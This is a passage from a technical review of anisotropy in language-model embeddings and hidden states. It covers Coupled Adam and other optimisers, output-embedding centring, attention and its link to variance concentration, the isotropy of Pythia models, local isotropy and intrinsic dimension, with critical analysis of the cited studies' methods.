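where η is the learning rate. If every token had the same factor, the covariance would be zero.

### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose a remedy called Coupled Adam, which scales every token's gradient by the same factor. For each coordinate of the embeddings, it replaces the tokens' separate values of v with their average over the vocabulary. In the example above, the average squared gradient is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04)/3 = 0.127, so Coupled Adam divides all three gradients by its square root, 0.356, and the updates add up to zero again. Unlike plain gradient descent, Coupled Adam still adjusts the overall step size automatically.

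Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used Adam or Coupled Adam for the embeddings. With 125 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens, Coupled Adam raised I(W) from 0.10 to 0.83, lowered the mean-norm ratio from 0.82 to 0.03 and reduced the loss from 3.03 to 2.97. The correlation between embedding length and token frequency went from −0.66 to 0.77. Under Adam, rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors, as one would expect if they had drifted further.

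The correlation between word pairs' cosines and human similarity ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.57. The shift probably does not account for all of that increase, because OpenAI's GPT-2 small has a similarly low I(W) of 0.12 and scores about 0.65 on the same benchmarks without correction. The increase was much smaller in the larger models, for example from 0.54 to 0.67 in the longest run.

The effect on the loss depended on the amount of training data:

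| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam | Mean-norm ratio, Adam | Mean-norm ratio, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 5B | 3.14 | 3.12 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 125M | 20B | 3.03 | 2.97 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 760M | 5B | 2.85 | 2.86 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 760M | 20B | 2.68 | 2.65 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 2.433 | 2.448 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 2.278 | 2.277 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
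| 2.6B | 52B | 2.257 | 2.273 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 2.131 | 2.129 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The two largest models did worse with Coupled Adam when trained on roughly the amount of data that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Average accuracy on seven tasks also fell, from 0.451 to 0.441 for the model with 2.6 billion parameters. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect the cause was the larger batches in these runs, which meant fewer optimisation steps. With four times as much data, Coupled Adam was ahead by 0.001 and 0.002. Each large model had only one training run, so these small leads are best treated as ties. The evidence that Coupled Adam removes most of the shift is much stronger than the evidence that it improves large models.

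Training the 125-million-parameter model's embeddings using plain gradient descent with momentum, at a specially tuned learning rate, gave an I(W) of 0.98 and a loss of 3.00 after 20 billion tokens. This loss was lower than Adam's but higher than Coupled Adam's, so removing the shift did no harm here, and Coupled Adam's automatic scaling also helped.

The other experiment multiplied Coupled Adam's averaged v by factors from 1/32 to 32, which changes the size of the embedding updates. I(W) ranged from 0.01 to 0.97, but the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99 and the mean-norm ratio never exceeded 0.06. The largest updates gave the lowest I(W) and produced embeddings with an average length of about 22. Long vectors can thus have a very low I(W) with hardly any relative shift and little change in loss.

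Coupled Adam does not remove the shift completely. In the longest run, the mean-norm ratio was still 0.14. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes the remaining shift, since a tied table also receives gradients through the model's input, and those need not sum to zero. They did not test this, but they point to earlier work that found more isotropic embeddings in Pythia models, which do not tie their weights.

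### Other optimisers

Kar's analysis shows that any other optimiser that only adds up past gradients also preserves the mean. Muon does too, because it mixes the coordinates of the momentum in the same way for every token, as does Shampoo, an older method that also works on whole matrices. Methods that rescale tokens separately generally do not preserve the mean.

Kar checked this on a small classifier with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. After 300 steps, the mean output embedding was unchanged to within rounding error under gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and Coupled Adam. It had moved by 0.66 under Adam, 0.53 under Adafactor and 0.36 under Lion. These amounts are not comparable because the learning rates differed.

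Models trained with Muon can still have the shift, because standard versions of Muon use AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the embedding and output tables. *MuonIO* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces AdamW for these tables with a rule that divides each token's momentum vector by that vector's length. This rule uses less memory and improved perplexity in the paper's Llama-style models. By Kar's argument, however, it should not preserve the mean embedding. In the three-token example, it would move the embeddings by +1, −1 and −1, as Adam does on its first step. *AF-Muon* (2026), which also avoids AdamW, clips the update for each token's row in a tied table. It had the lowest validation loss in all nine settings tested, but clipping some rows and not others can also shift the mean.

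A direct solution is to remove the shared component from each update. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) derives this projection from the fact that adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. In training runs modelled on Gemma 3 1B, output updates of this kind reduced logit growth.

### Effects on predictions

The same property of the softmax makes the shift less harmful than the term "degeneration" suggests. Adding a vector u to every output embedding adds u·h to every logit, and the softmax cancels this shared term. In an untied model without weight decay, the shift therefore changes no prediction, and the loss does not penalize it. In a small language model that Kar trained with Adam, the average logit drifted from 0 to −46.8.

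Adam also distorts the predictions for rare tokens, a separate effect that centring cannot repair. In Kar's model, tokens expected in fewer than one in twenty batches typically received about 7% of the probability that their frequency warranted. Raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999, which makes v average over a longer period, brought this to 94%. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that uses the largest v so far, mostly avoided this bias but still shifted the mean.

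The shift can cause harmful rounding errors. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, give the example of one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding 128.5 to 128 reduces this to 0.091. Centring the logits would bring them close to zero, where the number format is much more precise.

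To test whether this affects training, Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. Without any safeguard, the logits diverged at high learning rates and training failed. Subtracting the mean output embedding after every step largely prevented this. For the largest untied model, it reduced the gap to the best loss, averaged across learning rates, from 0.412 to 0.061. Soft-capping, which limits the size of the logits but leaves the embeddings shifted, did about as well, at 0.073. The shift therefore seems to harm training by producing large logits.

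### The link to hidden states

This does not explain the cone in the hidden states. The cancellation argument applies to output embeddings because they are parameters coupled through a softmax, whereas hidden states are computed for each input and have no such constraint. The drift itself depends on the hidden states already being unevenly spread across directions. Each update to an output embedding lies along h or, under Adam, a rescaled version of h, so if the hidden states were spread evenly, successive updates would largely cancel.

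The shift also can't easily spread from the output embeddings to the hidden states. The gradient that reaches a hidden state is Σ pᵢeᵢ − eₜ, and a vector shared by all the embeddings cancels out of it. In an untied model, the drift of the output embeddings therefore affects the rest of the network only through rounding and weight decay. Weight tying carries the shift to the input, but GPT-2's average cosine similarity is far higher in the last layer than in the embedding table, so most of the hidden states' cone must have another source.

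## Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

If drifting output embeddings do not cause the cone in the hidden states, the transformer architecture might. Godey and colleagues argue that it does, having found high average cosines in transformers for text, speech and images. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, offer the larger Pythia models as a counterexample. Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training. Much of the dispute depends on which layer one measures.

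### Bytes, speech and images

Rare words are the usual explanation for the shift in token embeddings, so Godey and colleagues looked for anisotropy in transformers that do not rely on a large vocabulary of words. ByT5, for example, reads and writes single bytes, and CANINE reads characters. On Wikipedia text, every such model had a high average cosine in at least one layer. The models that also predict bytes or characters seemed more anisotropic than those that predict words or pieces of words, the reverse of what the rare-word explanation suggests. The test is imperfect because some bytes and characters are rare too.

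Speech and images provide a cleaner test. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. The image transformers BEiT and DeiT also had high values in some layers, but ViT had low values throughout and MiT was close to isotropic.

Most of the convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, had average cosines near zero. Godey and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation helps, because it subtracts each coordinate's mean over a batch of images. It can't be the whole reason, since ConvNeXt doesn't use it and was still isotropic. ResNet-50 was the only exception to the near-zero averages, even though it uses batch normalisation. Each of its blocks ends by setting negative values to zero, so no two of its vectors can have a negative cosine, which probably explains the high average cosines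 in its early layers.

Godey and colleagues group CvT with the convolutional networks, but it is a transformer with convolutions added, and it was isotropic. MiT also combines attention with convolutions. These hybrids weaken the contrast between the two architectures, and CvT shows that self-attention does not always lead to a high average cosine, at least in image models.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether a common shift explains the high cosines. For each model, they measured the correlation across layers between the length of the mean hidden state and the average cosine. The rank correlation was significant for most of the text models, but not for GPT-2, HuBERT, the base version of Whisper or most of the convolutional networks. They concluded that anisotropy does not always occur with a shift.

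This test can't support that conclusion. The average cosine is essentially the squared length of the mean unit vector, so a high value always means that the vectors share a direction. The length of the ordinary mean also depends on the vectors' lengths, which change from layer to layer. If every vector has length 10 in one layer and 100 in the next, and the length of their mean rises from 5 to 30, the average cosine falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

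### Queries, keys and sharp attention

Godey and colleagues propose that hidden states become anisotropic as a side effect of training attention to be sharp, meaning that a few positions receive most of the weight. An attention head computes a query, q = W_Q x + b_Q, from the hidden state x at each position, and computes a key, k, in the same way. A softmax over the dot products qᵢ·kⱼ then gives the weight that position i places on position j. In their account, training favours sharp attention, and queries and keys produce it by drifting along a shared direction, which makes their dot products larger.

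Their first experiment used a single transformer block with BERT's initial, untrained weights. They fed it 16 sequences of 512 random token embeddings and added the same vector to every embedding to imitate a common shift. A short vector had little effect on the attention weights, but longer ones made them sharper. At every length, the block's outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than its inputs.

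Diffuse attention may be a simpler explanation for that last result than sharp attention. An untrained head gives nearly equal weight to all 512 positions, so it adds almost the same average to each of them, which makes the vectors in a sequence more alike.

The second experiment tracked queries and keys through the training of MultiBERT, a re-creation of BERT with published checkpoints. In almost every head, the mean query and mean key became aligned, tending to point in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. Two random directions in a head's 64 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.13 in absolute value, and the alignment in many heads was far stronger. Over the same period, attention became sharper in every layer.

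The algebra of the softmax complicates the explanation. Write each query as the mean query q̄ plus a deviation q̃ᵢ, and each key as the mean key k̄ plus a deviation k̃ⱼ. Then

qᵢ·kⱼ = q̄·k̄ + q̃ᵢ·k̄ + q̄·k̃ⱼ + q̃ᵢ·k̃ⱼ.

The first two terms are the same for every j, so they add the same number to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. The product of the two means, which the alignment makes larger, therefore has no effect on BERT's attention.

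A long mean query can still sharpen attention by magnifying differences between the keys in the third term. If this term gives three keys scores of 1, 0 and 0, the first receives 58% of the weight. Doubling the length of the mean query doubles the scores and raises the first key's share to 79%. But this preference is the same for every query, as in an attention sink. The alignment of the means matters only if the keys also differ in how far they extend along their mean. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Pythia, are an exception because they rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The product of the means then varies with the distance between two tokens and does not cancel.

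Drifting queries also do not require a cone in the hidden states, because the bias b_Q can shift the queries even if the hidden states have a mean of zero. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations rather than causes and did not prove that sharp attention needs anisotropic queries and keys.

### The Pythia models

Machina and Mercer measured the anisotropy of Pythia's output embeddings with the partition-function score I(W). For the hidden states, they computed the average cosine over whole collections of text from Pythia's training data.

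| Pythia sizes | Average cosine, middle layers | Average cosine, end of network | I(W), output embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, 160M | fairly low | jumps upwards | lowest of all models compared |
| 410M | fairly low | falls after a gradual rise | 0.73–0.82 |
| 1.4B, 6.9B | high | drops sharply, to 0.14 for 6.9B | 0.73–0.82 |
| 1.0B, 2.8B, 12B | not measured | not measured | 0.73–0.82 |

Machina and Mercer call the models with at least 410 million parameters isotropic. In earlier work, the best isotropy score for output embeddings was 0.52. Centring raised the larger Pythia models' scores almost to 1, so their remaining anisotropy was mostly a shift common to all the vectors. Even these models are not strictly isotropic. An average cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, but in 4,096 dimensions it is nine times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions.

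The final normalisation step helps to explain the low cosines at the end of the network. Gao and colleagues had argued that its learned bias b almost always leaves the hidden states on one side of a plane through the origin, but what matters is how large b is relative to the learned scale g. If the scaled vectors average zero and the typical entry of b is r times the typical entry of g, the bias alone produces an average cosine of about

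r² / (1 + r²).

This is 0.5 when r = 1 and 0.01 when r = 0.1. The isotropic Pythia models had the smallest biases relative to their scales. During training, their biases stayed small while their scales grew, whereas both grew in the 70M model as it became anisotropic. Machina and Mercer describe the larger models as optimising the final normalisation for isotropy. But nothing in the loss rewards isotropy, and they do not explain why training has this effect in Pythia and not in other large models.

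They also dispute the theory that rare tokens drift steadily away from the hidden states. The proof by Gao and colleagues identifies the best possible embedding for a rare token, but gradient descent may never reach it. The embeddings also didn't change steadily during training. In the 70M model, I(W) fell sharply at first, recovered until about a third of the way through training, and then collapsed almost to zero. In the 6.9B model, it declined gently and settled at about 0.77. Once the hidden states share a direction, successive updates to the embeddings add up, which could explain why the collapse accelerated but does not explain what started it.

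Machina and Mercer suspect that the larger Pythia models are isotropic because they do not tie their input and output embeddings. Their own comparisons suggest that untied embeddings are not enough. The 70M and 160M Pythia models also have untied embeddings but were the least isotropic of all. GPT-NeoX-20B has untied embeddings and a similar architecture and training data, but was clearly less isotropic than the larger Pythia models. Testing the explanation properly would require training the same model with and without tying.

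### Middle layers and last layers

Most of the evidence in the two papers is compatible. Godey and colleagues count a model as anisotropic if any of its layers has a high average cosine, and Pythia-6.9B meets that standard in its middle layers. Machina and Mercer call the same model isotropic because of its last layer and output embeddings. The last figure is measured after the final normalisation and the middle ones are measured on hidden states before it, so the comparison between layers is slightly uneven. But the cosine had already begun to drop in the last transformer layer, before that normalisation.

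Pythia-410M is the stronger counterexample because its average cosine similarity stays fairly low in most layers. But it is extremely anisotropic when measured by how much of the hidden states' total squared length lies along a single direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's hidden state becomes enormous at layer 5, whatever the text, and that from there one direction accounts for nearly all of the squared length.

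Both results can be true, because one very long vector can dominate the total squared length while hardly affecting the average cosine. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues include the first token and do not centre the vectors, so their measure is weak evidence of how ordinary tokens are spread.

They also showed that the huge activation causes the concentration. When they removed the first feed-forward network's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, both the concentration and the attention sinks disappeared. Without intervention, the concentration weakens in the last layers of most models, as the other tokens' vectors grow longer and the first token no longer dominates. Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia-1.4B follow the same pattern.

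Calling anisotropy "inherent" to transformers is too strong if it means that every transformer must be anisotropic in every layer. MiT, CvT and, to a large extent, ViT are exceptions, as are the last layers of the larger Pythia models. Still, training a transformer on text normally produces a strong common shift or a few dominant directions somewhere in the network.

### Networks without attention

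If attention causes anisotropy, networks without attention should be more isotropic. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared the transformers Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B with Mamba models of the same sizes, using about 500,000 hidden states per layer. In the transformers, one principal component accounted for much of the variance, while Mamba's variance was spread far more evenly across components. Llama and Qwen models resembled the other transformers.

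Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers, gives more direct evidence. The top component's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and gradually fell over the following Mamba layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz see this as a strong sign that attention drives the concentration. They also describe IsoScore as rising after attention layers, but this is probably a mistake, since a higher IsoScore would mean a more even spread. They do not mention excluding outlier tokens, so massive activations in a few tokens could account for much of the difference. Attention would still be partly responsible in that case, because massive activations are closely connected to attention sinks.

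These results concern variance concentration, which is distinct from a common shift. A common shift can arise without attention, although attention may well add to it in transformers. The small Mamba model that Wagh and Singh studied has no attention, yet its raw states all pointed in almost the same direction. They tried to reduce this by changing the state update to remove half of each new input's component along the current state, but without retraining, the average cosine did not change. ELMo and skip-gram vectors, which also don't use attention, have a common shift too.

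### Frequent tokens and tangent directions

Another explanation combines the data with the way gradients work. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) first measured how far each token's embedding moves during training. They recorded its position at a series of checkpoints after the initial warm-up and calculated the average distance from the centre of those positions. In Pythia and Hugging Face's small SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency.

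In EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked tokens, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the masking objective, or balancing languages in the training data, weakens the effect. They regard EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same phenomenon, partly because the smallest and largest distances still showed a mild trend. But the larger model's correlation has the opposite sign from the effect, so that model is better described as showing no clear effect.

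Under their theory, these movements are random variation around an ideal position, with frequent tokens staying close to it and rare tokens varying more. But the distance measure can't distinguish random variation from steady drift, and Adam is known to make rare tokens drift.

Suppose the vectors in a small neighbourhood lie on a smooth curved sheet. Near any point, the sheet is close to a flat plane, and the directions along that plane are called tangent directions. A vector a small distance t from the point along the sheet departs from the plane by an amount proportional to t². With a curvature of 1 and a distance of 0.1, the departure is about 0.005.

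The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and an error signal propagated back from the loss. Inputs that extend far along the sheet but barely away from it should therefore produce gradients mostly along the sheet. Training then makes the layer more sensitive to these tangent directions, so later gradients align with them even more. According to Bernas and colleagues, this feedback concentrates the representations in a few directions, especially early in training.

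The argument relies on strong assumptions, namely a smooth sheet near each point, vectors that stay close to that point, and an early stage of training. Bernas and colleagues themselves cite evidence that token embeddings often do not form a single smooth surface. The argument also gives only upper bounds on the gradients along the sheet and away from it, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller gradient. In addition, the theory concerns the spread of inputs that a layer receives, but the measurements track how a token's embedding moves between checkpoints. These are different because every occurrence of a token has the same embedding at any one training step. Finally, the calculation first subtracts the local mean, so it could explain variance concentration but not a common shift.

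To test the theory, Bernas and colleagues chose 24 tokens in each of ten language models. For each token and layer, they collected activations from the first 30% of training and used the 4 to 12 principal components that best captured their variation as a stand-in for the tangent directions. They then measured how much of the gradient's squared length, or energy, lay in this subspace and how much lay in a perpendicular subspace of the same dimension.

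The fitted directions usually contained far more energy than the random perpendicular subspaces they were compared with. The ratio was about 1,200 after the first layer of OLMo-1B early in training, but only 1.6 in the last layer of the larger EuroBERT late in training. Each comparison used only 20 random subspaces, so the p-value could not fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the effect.

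A more serious weakness is that the control subspaces match the fitted ones in dimension but not in variance. The gradient is a product of activations and error signals, so it tends to be large in the directions where the activations vary most. If the activations had 100 times more variance in the fitted directions than in the control directions, the energy ratio would be about 100 even if the error signals were unrelated to the activations. Shuffling the error signals between tokens would have been a better control.

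In a second test, Bernas and colleagues removed the fitted directions from the gradients and measured how much isotropy increased in the remainder. In the middle layer of the larger EuroBERT, early in training, this raised isotropy by 24%, while removing the control directions lowered it by 0.2%. Late in training the effect was often smaller, and in the last layer of Pythia-160M it reversed. The test shows that gradients and activations are concentrated in much the same directions, but not that the gradients caused the concentration, because it would carry over from the activations to the gradients anyway.

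The theory also predicts that the effect is strongest for frequent tokens. In Pythia-1B, early changes to the embedding of "to" had 129 times as much energy in its fitted directions as expected by chance, compared with 3.3 times for "generator". In OLMo-1B, however, the ratio for the rare token "robust" was 14.9, close to the 16.2 for "for". Bernas and colleagues fitted the directions to the same changes they tested, so values above 1 are expected and only the differences between tokens are informative.

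### Architecture, objective and data

The evidence that architecture plays a role is strongest for variance concentration. Removing one feed-forward contribution to the first token eliminated the concentration in Llama 3 8B, and in Jamba2 the concentration rose and fell with layer type. The evidence for the common shift is mostly correlational. Normalisation clearly affects the shift, since its scales and biases can reduce or increase it just before the output.

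The training objective's effect on output embeddings is well understood. The softmax and Adam together make them drift. Anisotropic hidden states don't seem to require a particular objective, since they occur in models that predict the next token, fill in masked text or learn from unlabelled speech. Machina and Mercer knew of no isotropic model trained on masked text, but that could be because researchers had examined so few models.

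Uneven word frequencies contribute to the drift of rare tokens, but they aren't necessary for anisotropic hidden states, which also occur in speech and image models. EuroBERT differs from Pythia and SmolLM2 in both data and objective, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

Ordinary training settings also matter. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 language models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters. Small batches and weak weight decay each lowered the effective rank of the output embeddings, so the vectors were spread over fewer directions. Batch size had less effect in the larger models.

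Most of these models had an I(W) of about 0.5, and those with weak weight decay scored lower. This fits the softmax account of the shift, because weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so penalises the shared vector that the loss ignores. Last-layer hidden states varied much less between training settings and had low average cosines, so Kulkarni and colleagues advise against using output embeddings and hidden states interchangeably.

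Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a 14-million-parameter model to match the smallest Pythia model, whose effective rank drops abruptly late in training. The only intended difference in architecture was that Pythia runs its attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, while the new model ran them one after the other. The new model's effective rank did not collapse. The researchers suggest that the parallel design may contribute to the collapse, but the larger Pythia models share that design and keep fairly isotropic output embeddings, so the design can't be sufficient on its own.

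## What structure appears when the cone is examined locally?

The measures used so far treat all of a model's hidden states as one cloud. If the cloud consists of several separate clusters, its mean and covariance mostly describe how the clusters are arranged, and each cluster could be isotropic even though the whole is not. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces (manifolds) in the hidden states of models such as BERT, and concluded that the space is isotropic when each cluster is considered separately. Later papers call this property local isotropy.

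### Centring each cluster

*How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) summarises the procedure as sorting the vectors into clusters and then subtracting each cluster's own mean from its members. Cai and colleagues judged the result by cosine similarity, and arithmetic largely guarantees that the average cosine will then be near zero. If n vectors have a mean of zero, the average dot product between two different ones is

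−(mean squared length) / (n − 1),

which for 100 vectors of equal length gives an average cosine of −0.01. Between two clusters that each have a mean of zero, the average dot product is exactly zero. Only large differences in length can move the average cosine far from these values. This holds for any grouping, including a random one or a single group that contains everything.

*Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) extends the finding to sentence embeddings of invoices. Centring made the embeddings almost perfectly isotropic, to a similar degree whether the groups were the true accounting labels or clusters found by an algorithm. The paper infers that both groupings cause the anisotropy. But the test compares similarities within and between groups after centring, so random groups should pass it too.

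Local centring is more informative about variance concentration. The covariance matrix of the whole cloud is the average covariance within clusters plus the covariance of the cluster means. Centring each cluster removes the second term, which spans at most k − 1 directions for k clusters. If the remaining variance is spread evenly across directions, the concentration came from the separation between clusters.

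Even this does not show that the groups are real. K-means, the usual clustering algorithm, chooses k groups to minimise the squared distance from each point to its group's mean, so it cuts any elongated cloud across its longest direction. The earlier Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions, with a variance of 768 in one coordinate and 1 in the others, has no clusters and a participation ratio of 4. Cutting it in half across the long coordinate and centring each half leaves 36% of the variance along that coordinate and raises the ratio to 14. With 20 slices, the variance falls to about 5 and the ratio rises to about 750, close to the 768 of a perfectly isotropic cloud. To show local isotropy convincingly, a study would have to find groups that are more isotropic than those produced by clustering a random cloud with the same covariance in the same way.

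Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, repeated the test with the partition-function score, which is 1 for an isotropic set. They applied k-means to hidden states from a sentence-similarity benchmark and averaged five runs:

| Clusters centred | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
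| 1 | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 9 | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

BERT and RoBERTa have been described as almost isotropic after clustering, but that overstates a score of 0.262. Both models' scores were still rising at 20 clusters. This rise is not evidence of distinct clusters, because dividing a single elongated cloud would produce the same pattern.

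GPT-2's hidden states stayed far from isotropic after local centring, which Rajaee and Pilehvar saw as contradicting Cai and colleagues. They attributed the contradiction to the choice of measure. In a plot of the centred states, the points were spread along a line, so the cosines between random pairs averaged near zero even though the cloud was plainly uneven.

The size of the gap between GPT-2 and the other models is less meaningful, because the partition-function score depends on the length of the vectors. If the centred cloud were Gaussian, dividing all of GPT-2's vectors by ten would raise its final score from 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ to 0.34, above BERT's. Vector length probably also explains the jump of more than 150 orders of magnitude between one cluster and three. GPT-2 has a few extremely long hidden states, and k-means tends to put such outliers in their own cluster, where they no longer distort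 the mean of the rest.

Rudman and colleagues also tested the models in this dispute, using Wikipedia text. GPT, GPT-2, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT all had an IsoScore below 0.18 in every layer, equivalent to a participation ratio below about 140 out of 768. IsoScore does not depend on the mean, so the common shift cannot explain these low values. But the scores describe each cloud as a whole, and the variance within clusters may be more even.

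### What the clusters contain

Many of the clusters correspond to grammar more than to meaning. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that most contained punctuation, such as full stops and commas, and others contained very common words such as "the" and "of". The position of a full stop within its cluster depended on the form of its sentence. To test this, they took 200 groups of six sentences with the same structure but different meanings, and measured what share of a token's nearest neighbours came from the same group. That share fell when they removed each cluster's leading principal components, so those directions must carry information about sentence structure.

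Verbs were arranged partly by tense. Rajaee and Pilehvar used a collection of about 37,000 sentences in which annotators had marked the sense of each word, and measured average distances between occurrences of the same verb:

| Model | Same tense, different meaning | Different tense, same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.19 | 50.86 |
| BERT | 14.24 | 14.87 |
| RoBERTa | 6.31 | 6.86 |

A change of tense moved a verb's representation 4% to 9% further than a change of meaning did. Removing the leading components of each cluster reversed this order in all three models, but the remaining differences were about 2% or less. A random cloud with the same covariance could not reproduce this result, because the comparison depends on labels that k-means did not use.

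Clusters can also reflect vector length. The invoice study tested the hidden state of the marker that DeBERTa places at the start of each text. With richer input text, the best number of clusters fell from 52 to 2, the effective number of dimensions fell from 10 to 1, and the cosine similarity exceeded 0.99. Both the clusters and the first principal component mainly tracked vector length.

These groupings bear on the definition of isotropy as well, since Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh argue that strict isotropy requires the absence of clusters.

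### Local intrinsic dimension

Cai and colleagues also found low-dimensional manifolds, which require a different kind of measurement. The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data nearby. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although its points vary along three principal components. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) favors nonlinear estimates for this reason, since principal components are straight and cannot follow a curved manifold.

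The standard two-neighbour method uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a d-dimensional region at this small scale. The volume within a distance r is then proportional to rᵈ. Once we know r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius, so it lies within r₂/m of the centre with probability m⁻ᵈ. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore satisfies

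P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ.

If F is the proportion of ratios up to m, then d = −log(1 − F)/log m, and the slope of a straight line through the origin, fitted to all the ratios, estimates d. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.014 in 50, because all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance. Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling the cloud does not change the ratios, so the method does not detect a common shift.

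A nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension also needs a baseline. It assumes that points are spread evenly within each neighbourhood, but in many dimensions even the nearest neighbours are too far away for this to hold. By a standard approximation for extreme values, 4,096 points from a round Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions would give an estimate of only about 150. A Gaussian cloud with concentrated variance would give an even lower estimate, despite containing no curved surface. An estimate far below the number of coordinates therefore does not by itself show that the data lie on a manifold.

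### Changes during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the top component's share of the variance peaked in the middle layers of left-to-right models. They also tracked this share and a two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension in several models during training. In BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the top component's share grew and then stabilised. The intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply and then declined. They interpret this as two phases, in which the model first spreads information over more dimensions and then compresses it into more compact concepts.

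One direction can take a growing share of the variance while the data occupy more dimensions, because the two measures are sensitive to different tokens. A few massive activations can dominate the variance, but each token contributes one ratio to the two-neighbour estimate, however long its vector is. The growing share could therefore come from a handful of tokens and the changing dimension from all the others. Removing the outliers at each checkpoint would test this. Massive activations could also explain the peak in the middle layers, since in many models they appear in an early layer and lose their dominance near the last layer.

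Razzhigaev and colleagues checked that the timing of the rise and fall did not correlate with the warm-up period, when the learning rate is still increasing. For some models, they also tried two other local estimators, which gave correlated results. But they did not compare the estimates with those from random data of the same covariance. A change in the eigenvalues alone could alter the estimated dimension, so the decline only suggests a more compact manifold.

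*Less is More* (2025) applies the two-neighbour method separately to the neighbourhoods of individual hidden states to track how local dimension changes during fine-tuning. Its examples include an emotion-recognition task and an arithmetic task on which the model shows grokking, a sudden improvement on new problems long after it has memorised the training set. Falls in the mean local dimension tended to accompany and predict better performance. This agrees with the second phase of training that Razzhigaev and colleagues describe, when their models kept improving as the dimension fell. In the first phase, however, the dimension rises while language models are improving fastest, so a lower dimension is not always a sign of progress.

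### Directions learned by sparse autoencoders

A different approach studies the directions in which a model represents individual concepts. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b,

where the dᵢ are learned directions, called features, only a few of the coefficients fᵢ are non-zero, and b is a constant vector. The set of directions forms a cloud of its own, in which each feature counts once, however often it is active.

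Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, examined this cloud at three scales in Google's Gemma-2-2B. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the well-known one in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". They clustered the differences between all pairs of features but found mostly noise.

The model's hidden states for pairs of words with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals, did not form good parallelograms either. The differences between paired hidden states varied most with word length, which is irrelevant to the relation. Removing such irrelevant variation with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labelled groups well relative to the spread within each group, made the parallelograms much clearer. This positive result applies to hidden states, not to the features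 themselves. It also needs a control with shuffled relation labels, because discriminant analysis can separate almost any groups when there are few examples in a space with thousands of coordinates.

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that are active together also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features from layer 12 were active within the same blocks of 256 tokens. They then clustered the features by this record, without using their directions, and called the resulting groups lobes. One lobe was most active on code and mathematics. When there were three lobes, another specialised in short messages and dialogue, and the third in scientific papers.

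The lobes matched the geometry far better than chance. Their agreement with clusters based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat one trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. With so many features, even a modest relation would be many standard deviations above chance, so these figures are better evidence that the relation exists than that it is strong.

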